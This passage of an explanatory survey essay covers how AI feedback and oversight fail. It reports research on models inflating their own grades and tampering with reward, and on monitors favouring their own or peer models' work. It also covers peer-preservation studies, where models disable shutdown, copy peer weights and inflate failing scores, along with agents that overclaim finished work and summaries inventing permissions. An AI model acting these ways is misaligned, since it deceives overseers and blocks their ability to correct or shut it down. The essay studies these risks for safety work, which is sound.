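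The obvious remedies helped only partly. A list of permitted and forbidden tactics reduced misconduct at first, but further training largely undid the improvement. Training the models to detect invented claims made them almost perfect at it but barely changed how they argued. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic cut their use by more than half but made the models considerably less persuasive. This penalty reduced pressure and threats more than false or distorted claims. The same Qwen model played the juror, identified the forbidden tactics for the penalty and measured the result, so the experiment cannot show whether the prosecutors became more honest or partly learned which tactics that model fails to detect.

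### Raters who miss a change to their own choices

All of these methods assume that the recorded ratings are what people meant. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses, chose the better one and then explained the choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response and described it as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many then explained why the rejected response was better. One participant who had chosen the other answer about Venus praised the replacement as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

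Wu also measured how much damage such errors do by randomly swapping labels in the training data of two reward models. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's agreement with people's choices, the usual check on a reward model, by less than one percentage point. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses, while the same effect in the larger model took 33%. Swapping labels on the closest comparisons did far more harm than swapping them on the easy ones. With half of all labels swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses was no better than picking at random, but the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

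Replacing the raters with AI judges only partly solves the problem. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some of the lower rates depended on the judge being able to reread its own explanation. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier answer contained only a choice and no explanation. Most judges also reversed their choice when Wu described it correctly but pressed them to change it.

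Wu made the swaps, so this experiment shows that raters have a weakness, but not that a model learned to exploit it. The raters also had little at stake, and the head of a team would probably remember an important decision better. But the result is relevant wherever an AI records what people decided. An assistant might write that a team chose to penalize videos labelled harmful when the team had chosen to penalize regretted minutes. The team could approve that draft without noticing the error, so its approval is weak evidence that the record is right.

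### Models that can set or edit their own score

A model that grades its own work doesn't need to persuade anyone. Suppose the highest grade is worth 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Giving itself the top grade now earns at least 1 − r more than honest work, and it can give itself the top grade at every later step whichever it does now. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that under these conditions inflating the grade is always the best strategy, however much weight the model puts on future rewards. (Wireheading is another name for tampering with one's own reward signal.)

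The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three tasks: simple arithmetic, judging whether a film review is positive, and summarizing news. In one version, the model's grade of its own work was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure.

When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the summaries' quality, measured by overlap with a reference summary, remained at about 0.05. With an outside reward and no self-grading, reward and quality both stayed at about 0.20. Grade inflation was much smaller on film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic while keeping an accuracy of 0.75.

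Taking the grade out of the reward removed much of the inflation, but the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. A high self-grade is weak evidence that a model has learned to tamper, because some of these models were overconfident without any reward for it. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades to affect whether people deploy it, even when the grades don't count as reward, though their small models showed no sign of this.

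In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues tested whether a model that learns minor exploits will go on to serious ones. Their series of training tasks began by rewarding flattery and led up to a task where the model could edit the file that set its own reward. Williams and colleagues point out that serious tampering was very rare and appeared only after a carefully constructed series of tasks. The low rate is weak evidence of what would happen with more training, because reinforcement can strengthen even a rare behaviour that earns reward.

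Anthropic's November 2025 study came closer to normal practice by using the company's own training environments. It reported that when a Claude model learned to exploit flaws in how those environments scored it, the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a general way this can happen, in which a model that keeps exploiting imperfect evaluators learns a broader habit of pursuing whatever it can get them to reward.

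Later work with open models also found reward hacking, but much less of the wider misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with publicly available models, tasks and tools. The models consistently learned to exploit the scoring. Some then behaved very badly in some tests, but not consistently or at high rates across models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the wider misbehaviour reached about 4–12% in the strongest cases, varied a lot between runs and appeared mostly in tests of whether a model would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Disrupting a monitor matters most here because it would remove the flags that a revision depends on.

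*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes its own experiment, in which the models again learned to exploit the scoring but showed no wider misbehaviour. Nobody had told these models about the exploits, whereas one version of the Institute's experiment first trained the models on documents describing the exploits. That may explain the different results, but this paper's tasks were also different, and probably less realistic than Anthropic's.

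### Simulated users and rewards chosen to be exploitable

The experiments with editable scores show what training reinforces once a model has access to its score, but not how often deployed models have that access. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which trained models that could rewrite the tests grading their code, says this setup is meant to make the behaviour visible and doesn't represent production systems. It adds that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than the remedy it studies. A company can protect a reward file this way, but not a reader's opinion, because a report is useful only if someone reads it.

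Another reason for doubt is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that their users needn't resemble most real people, because training can find and exploit a very small minority. This is a good argument that the risk exists, but it doesn't show how easily a model could identify such people from the vaguer cues in real conversations, or whether it would meet them often enough to learn. Meta's trial had real users and produced needless goodbyes, but it also rewarded helpfulness and safety, which Williams's main experiments did not, and nobody in that trial looked specifically for vulnerable users.

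None of these experiments rewarded a model for the outcome of a revision. The rewards came within a few turns of conversation, while a new objective may take weeks to affect a report writer's score. When Williams and colleagues spread rewards over as many as ten turns, harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns, and they attributed this result to unstable training. Whether a language model would learn to protect its objective over several weeks is therefore still untested. Like the writer of cheerful reports, a model trained on immediate approval could still distort a revision without learning to protect its objective.

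## Tests of AI monitors: leniency toward themselves and other AI systems, and collusion

In the training experiments, models learned to mislead whoever scored them. A revision can also fail because the monitor lets a fault pass, even if the system under revision misleads nobody. At the video site, a problem that the monitor doesn't flag never reaches the Monday report, which makes it harder for a suspicious reader to catch than a slanted summary.

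### What collusion is and what causes it

Collusion means that a monitor recognizes misbehaviour and reports it as acceptable, whether or not it communicates with the system it monitors. A monitor that is too weak to spot a fault is not colluding. Testers can distinguish the two by showing the monitor the same fault under different conditions. If it identifies the fault in one condition and reports it as acceptable in another, lack of ability does not explain the false report.

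AI systems may collude by exchanging favours. For example, two coding agents that take turns reviewing each other's work might each pass the other's mistakes. Systems may also collude because they share a goal or reward. If the video site scores both its recommender and its monitor on minutes watched, a flag that leads to a penalty on regretted minutes lowers both scores. A shared bias can also lead a monitor to pass faults without any goal of doing so, for example if it trusts any text that resembles its own writing. This is better described as a collusion-like failure, because the monitor may not recognize the fault when it passes the work.

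A remedy for one cause may not work for another. Competition authorities break up cartels by offering leniency to a member that reports the others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that this assumes members deliberately cooperate and then deliberately betray each other. AI systems may collude without any internal state that corresponds to knowing they are doing so, in which case a monitor would have nothing to confess. Systems that do collude deliberately might take turns reporting each other to collect the reward.

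### The price of an honest report

Economists studied favours between supervisors and the people they supervise long before AI monitors existed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper later published as a 1986 article, models a principal who hires a supervisor to observe an agent. In its main example, a worker makes parts and a production engineer inspects a sample of them. The employer sees only that the parts arrived, and relies on the engineer to report how many are faulty. To encourage careful work, the employer pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

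If the employer can observe every payment, the engineer's normal fixed wage is enough to get an honest report, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. This fails once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Suppose a report of faults would cost the worker 10. The worker would give up anything less than 10 to prevent the report, and an engineer on a fixed wage would gain by accepting. To keep the engineer honest, the employer has to pay at least 10 extra for a report of faults. In general, a supervisor reports honestly only if the reward for honesty is at least as large as what the agent can offer for silence.

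Tirole expects that the favours usually don't involve money. He cites sociological studies of a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and withheld information from their superiors.

The employer is worse off if the engineer and the worker can contract privately before the work begins. In Tirole's extreme example, the employer then learns nothing, however much it pays, and would do better not to hire an engineer. The employer can recover some control by tying the engineer's pay to a later result that depends on quality, such as customer returns. A developer could similarly score a monitor on faults that people later confirm, but this works only if people sometimes find faults that the monitor did not report.

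### When silence needs no payment

Tirole's engineer loses nothing when the worker's pay falls, but a monitor may have its own stake in the verdict. Suppose flagging a problem reduces the monitor's own reward by *g*, and the system it monitors can offer *t* for silence. The monitor must then receive at least *g + t* for reporting honestly. The engineer's *g* is zero, so an employer can solve the problem by blocking secret payments, but a monitor that shares the recommender's reward has a positive *g* even if *t* is zero. If a flag would lead to a revision that reduces their shared score by 10, the monitor has as much reason to stay silent as an engineer whom the worker has offered 10. The two systems need no agreement for this to happen, so an auditor who read every message between them would not find one.

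Copies of one model don't always share a reward. The video site could score one copy on minutes watched and another on confirmed faults, and if each copy cared only about its own score, their interests would conflict. But they would share a goal if training had given both an aim about the world, such as keeping viewers watching. They could also coordinate without messaging each other, since each could estimate what the other would do by considering what it would do itself.

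Two copies of a model share habits of writing and judgement, whether or not they share a goal. Researchers have mostly tested whether these shared habits bias a model's verdicts, using existing models that received no reward for those verdicts. The results are therefore more relevant to bias than to the effects of shared rewards.

### Whether AI judges favour their own work

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models did this, including some whose answers the others ranked among the worst. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

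More precise criteria don't reliably remove this self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether outputs met conditions that a program can check, such as passing a particular software test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes (97% of its verdicts were correct). Nine of the 12 judges had ratios below 2 on the programming tests, and only two showed a statistically significant preference on instruction-following tests. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

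Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a less worrying explanation for many such results. A model often writes a wrong answer because the question is hard for it, and it may then misjudge answers to that question, whoever wrote them. To test this, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% probability of being the better choice. The average for other models' inferior answers was only 4.9 percentage points lower.

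Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, mostly with older models. Uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. A monitor with this uncertainty would still miss faults, but it would be about as lenient toward other systems' work as toward its own.

Familiarity may explain some of the preference that remains. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of older open models compared answers from all four families, but never their own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from the other judges. These answers were also more predictable to same-family judges, which assigned each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni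 and colleagues accounted for this predictability, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with a bias that has no goal behind it, since a monitor might pass a report because it resembles what the monitor would have written.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rate one another's choices. When the choices were unlabeled, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. They also had to exclude two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

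The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either their own or came from another language model. Describing a selection as the judge's own raised its average score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of its actual source. In a second test, on research proposals, the same label raised the overall score but lowered the feasibility score. In the medical study, however, revealing the authors' names slightly weakened self-preference.

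### Self-attribution bias

Placing an action in a model's own earlier output can affect the model's judgement of it more than telling the model who was responsible. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models by presenting the same kinds of action in different ways. In the baseline version, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, and the model rated the action's risk or correctness. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

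Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. One test used patches for real software bugs, which the researchers could check by running the software's tests. In the baseline, the ratings put a working patch above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. When a model rated its own patches, this fell to 92% if the conversation showed the patch being written in a previous turn, and to 89% if it was in the same turn. Self-attribution raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, so the ratings became less useful as well as higher.

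In another test, instructions hidden in the code led the models to write insecure patches. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were not typical, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction.

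Simply stating who had written a patch made little difference to risk ratings. For a given model, the average rating usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed an insecure patch to the model itself, another model or nobody. Chae and colleagues' labels also moved scores by less than half a point, though on a shorter scale, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

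Developers could easily miss self-attribution bias because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches, it ranked 99% of pairs correctly, even in the "previous turn" and "same turn" versions. The bias appeared when models rated their own work. A developer who relied on the fixed examples would overestimate the monitor and might set the alarm threshold too high.

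At the video site, this could happen if the team asked the model that just wrote the Monday report whether it left anything out. Testing the model on last year's reports, which staff wrote, might not reveal the problem. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, letting the model reason more did not consistently help. They note that moving the action to a new conversation avoids this particular failure relatively easily, although continuing the old one is cheaper. Their tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long, realistic work is unknown.

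### Peer-preservation

A monitor may also be lenient because of how its verdict would affect another system. In spring 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues reported that AI models sometimes act to stop other models from being shut down, a behavior the researchers call peer-preservation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three open Chinese models (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain.

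One scenario closely resembles the Monday report. The model reads a year of financial figures for another AI agent and writes a summary with a grade. The figures show steady losses, which call for a C under the company's guidelines, and a C leads to shutdown. In another scenario, the model marks 20 of the other agent's answers. The company will shut that agent down if its average falls below a threshold such as 80%, and accurate marking would put it below that.

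Other scenarios give the model more direct control. It can edit a file that switches the shutdown process on or off, or copy the other agent's weights (the numbers that define it) to a different server. Nobody asks the model to protect the other agent. It learns about their past dealings from a stored record, which includes a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

Kahn reports that all seven models showed significant rates of peer-preservation, which included raising a failing agent's score above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown process for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. A company can prevent both of these actions by denying its monitor access to the files. Inflated scores are more relevant to objective revision, because a monitor must report a judgement to do its job.

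Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse such tasks openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. A refusal can delay a revision, but it isn't collusion, because the team learns that the monitor objects and can ask someone else.

The researchers also varied whether a peer was present when the model itself faced shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown process in an average of 31% of trials with a peer present, compared with 1% without one. A developer who tested the model alone could therefore underestimate how often it would interfere with its shutdown when deployed alongside other agents.

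### Staged scenarios and repeated tests

Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) argue that the results may reflect how the researchers built the scenarios and that the models may have recognized they were in a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai was not surprised by the behaviour because the models learn from human writing and people tend to protect one another. Others objected that the study treated AI systems too much like people. Potter replied, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation", and explained that the name describes an outcome.

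For objective revision, that is a good answer to the complaint about motives, because a team that receives an inflated score will make the wrong decision whatever caused the inflation. It doesn't answer the complaint about staging, since a model that plays along with an obviously staged scenario might still grade honestly in real use.

The behaviour may have come from the wording of the prompts. Google DeepMind had found that earlier examples of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. However, the prompts did end with general instructions to keep working until the task was complete, including a statement that the model did not need permission.

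*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a later paper from the same group, includes a version without this ending and another that names real AI companies. The paper also tests models with a customer database in place of the peer's weights. If a model rescued the database just as often, that would show a general reluctance to delete valuable files rather than a tendency to protect its peers. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's weights when the researchers ran the scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to run real agents. The company in that test was still invented.

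An outside replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the original models and found the same general pattern in most scenarios. The models favoured peers in their evaluations, and did so more strongly when the record showed a good relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer describe the version people use.

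The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way showed no significant difference in leniency toward humans and AI peers, which counts against a special loyalty to other AI systems. A general reluctance to harm others, learned from human writing or from safety training, would be a simpler explanation for the leniency. Returning favours would explain only part of it, because the models were more lenient toward peers that had cooperated with them but also protected some that had not.

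At least one model, Kimi K2.5, seems more likely to have disobeyed its instructions deliberately than to have overlooked them. In 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with those instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification. This evidence is limited because another language model classified the transcripts, and because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

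The form of the behaviour can also change during training. In the replication, the rates of four kinds of misbehaviour added up to similar totals for three successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1). But between the first version and the last, the rate of copying a peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving worse when unmonitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have seen a large improvement, although the total fell only slightly.

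### What a lenient verdict reveals about motive

Safety researchers have long worried about deliberate collusion, in which a monitor recognizes an attack by a copy of itself and stays silent to help it succeed. Khullar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that their models were scheming in this way, yet the models still passed bad actions that they would have flagged in another conversation. Even if a developer could prove that a monitor had no hidden goals, they would therefore still need to check whether its flags were reliable.

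The same finding makes a monitor's failure to flag a faulty report weaker evidence that it is scheming, because ordinary bias could also explain the failure. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one monitor in 100 is scheming, and that a scheming monitor passes a particular faulty report 90% of the time. If other monitors passed it only 1% of the time, a monitor that passed it would have about a 48% chance of being a schemer. If ordinary bias led the other monitors to pass it 30% of the time, that chance would fall to about 3%.

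Investigators can narrow down why a monitor is lenient by changing one condition at a time. If the leniency disappears when the same action appears in a new conversation, self-attribution is a likely cause. If it disappears when a low score no longer leads to a shutdown, the monitor was probably responding to the consequences of its verdict. Developers could test for a shared incentive by training monitors that differ only in whether they share the monitored system's reward.

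A scheming monitor might behave well whenever a situation looked like a test, so the peer-preservation study also compared models' behaviour with and without apparent human oversight. Kahn reports that some models graded accurately when people seemed to be watching, but inflated scores or secretly saved a peer's weights when nobody seemed to be. Familiarity with a peer's writing cannot explain this difference, because the writing was the same in both conditions. The difference is stronger evidence of strategic behaviour than an inflated score alone, although a model imitating stories about loyal machines could produce the same pattern.

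## Current agents and laboratories: how reliable reports, summaries and drafts are

The monitors in those tests mostly judged invented cases. Developers already rely on what agents write about their own work, and evaluators have begun to compare these accounts with the logs. Whatever the cause, false and incomplete accounts are common enough to mislead people who are revising an objective. It is harder to tell whether the errors also favour the current objective, because few of the published figures were collected to test this.

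### Agents that report more work than they did

An agent overclaims when its final report describes work that its log shows it did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this with five file-review jobs. Two involved documents (a software team's backlog and a set of mathematical proofs), and three involved code, including a security audit and a decision on whether a payments service was ready to ship. The jobs were feasible, and all the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The agents were prompted to explain how they had scoped their reviews.

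Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models, usually 20 times per job, for a total of 1,140 runs. A script searched each log for text from every file and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of unread files. The table shows five of the models, and its last three columns give shares of the runs with at least one unread file.

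| Model | Runs with a file unread | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

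A report counts as misleading if it falsely claims a full review or doesn't mention that the review was incomplete. Between 59% and 96% of incomplete runs produced misleading reports, depending on the model. Grok-4.6 made false claims least often of the 12 models, but its reports left readers unaware that the review was incomplete in 76% of such runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.

Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each job, and agents missed more of them when they left gaps in their review. They missed 32.4% of the defects in runs that touched every file and 58.2% in runs that falsely claimed a full review. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew that someone should look again. At the video site, a Monday report might claim to cover every complaint when its writer had opened only some of them. If the report mentioned no health-scare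 complaints, the head of the team would take that as good news.

More capable models were no more open about gaps in their work than weaker models from the same family. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to delegate work to subagents (other AI agents that they direct). Requiring delegation improved coverage, but when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose this in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

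These rates do not describe everyday work. Smyth and colleagues chose jobs that demand thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar overselling in ordinary use, but its author mostly gives agents long or hard-to-check tasks, where the problem is more common and more visible. Writing a weekly report on several million viewers is also a long task that is hard to check, so the high rates may be more relevant to objective revision than to routine coding.

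*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests, these newer models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacles but did not by default.

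Training has not stopped models from misreporting their work. After its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Smyth's tests of the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading.

### Summaries that agents write for themselves

An agent on a long job eventually fills its context window. It then writes a summary, the software discards most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Each compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model that can keep running notes instead.

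Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for the opposite error, in which a summary adds a permission or restriction that never existed. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, carried out simulated office tasks such as merging customer records and publishing reports. Each task had a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do and whose approval it needed, so Chu could check the summaries against it.

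On fresh test tasks, 1.2% of Qwen's summaries contained an unsupported restriction and 0.1% contained an unsupported permission. For gpt-oss, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged.

In one case, Ben Mehta approved a name change and later withdrew his approval. In its summary, the agent wrote that he had approved the change on condition that a maintenance window opened. Chu restarted the task from the moment of compaction, either with this sentence or with neutral filler in its place. The agent made the change in two of four runs with the original sentence and in none with the filler.

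Across two sets of such tests, replacing the false permissions reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Unsupported restrictions had a less certain effect. In Chu's planned test, replacing them with filler produced no significant change, and a follow-up showed a small change that depended on a few tasks.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague instruction in the original prompt, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced this with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on test tasks. Requests for approvals that the agents needed hardly changed. However, the models were small and saw none of the original request after compaction, which may have given the summaries more influence than they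 have in commercial products.

OpenAI has found more obviously slanted summaries. Chu reports that, during reinforcement learning, OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's because they contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI said that better grading lowered the rate in later training runs.

Some strange instructions have no effect. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes another OpenAI case, in which a model working on a web service wrote in its summary that it did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, and the passage was missing from a later summary.

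If the coding assistant's summary at the video site wrongly listed a draft revision as approved by the team, the assistant might put the revision into effect without asking.

### What people at the laboratories read

AI monitors and summaries determine much of what staff see. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (June 2026) reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. At OpenAI, a frontier model checks about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and its review arrives about 30 minutes after a session.

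The article summarizes an analysis by Carlucci and colleagues that relies on public documents, so the figures come from the companies' own descriptions of their review, not from independent measurements. Anthropic's April 2026 figure of about 50 transcripts a week may count something different from the thirty summaries.

IT Brief Australia reports that people at OpenAI see only the interactions that appear problematic. One flagged interaction led OpenAI to revise a developer prompt, the standing instructions for an agent, because the wording had encouraged the behaviour. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The case shows how a flag can lead to a correction, although OpenAI changed the agent's instructions and not its training objective.

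Because reviewers open only the conversations that a monitor flags, they can find its false alarms but not the harmful conversations it missed. Carlucci and colleagues warn that developers may also remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. A rule may have caught nothing because there was no harm to catch or because it missed the harm that occurred.

They identify two other ways that monitoring could weaken. When a company introduces a new model, the monitor may keep comparing it with the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules. And as AI-written code and tests accumulate, reviewers may come to treat them as the standard for what is normal. If the agent consistently misses a type of problem, the tests meant to catch that problem could then miss it too.

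People can also miss problems in what they do review. In a study that Willison quotes from Anthropic, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission before acting. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic filter would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the filter did better, because it was making the filter the default, but the low refusal rate still suggests that a click on "approve" is weak evidence of careful review.

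### Models that draft their own rules and repair their own tests

Anthropic's constitution, dated 21 January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic states in the acknowledgements that Claude models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. This is an early example of AI agents helping to shape the rules that govern them, which Kolt (2026) expects in *Superintelligence and Law*. The acknowledgements do not identify the passages Claude drafted, so outsiders cannot judge how much the human authors changed them.

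Models also help maintain the tests that people use to judge them. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that it had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It noted that a misaligned model could use this position to influence the tools that measure its capabilities.

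A biased repair could be harder to notice than a biased summary. Suppose the video site's recommender also repaired the script that processes the regret survey. If the new script counted unanswered questions as "no regret", measured regret would fall, and the change might look like an ordinary way to handle missing data.

Claude has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude models pose, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes a section to this review. Models can be more lenient when they judge their own actions, so Claude's agreement would be weaker evidence than an outsider's. Specific criticisms would still be useful because people could check them.

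### User approval and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because the model had become excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

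Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update, began rolling it back within days, and later called the release the wrong decision.

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critic's essay, attributes the flattery to training on user ratings. OpenAI more cautiously blames a combination of changes. Either way, user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that the model is too eager to please them. The testers' doubts were more useful evidence, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

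Developers can also use people's reactions to look for faults in a model instead of to reward it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes having reasoning models read conversations for subtle signs that the user was badly served, even if the user did not notice. This might catch harmful flattery that received a thumbs-up, but people would then depend on another model to interpret the conversation correctly.

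### What outside evaluators have found

Outsiders sometimes review developers' safety claims, but often with limited access. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot run in those months to assess the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR published a lighter review of Anthropic's August claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

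Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

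The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well people and monitors can oversee frontier models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

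AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (restricted test environments), recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. These tests mostly show what models can do when instructed, not what they tend to do unprompted. But if models' reasoning becomes less informative, it will be harder to tell why a model wrote a misleading report.

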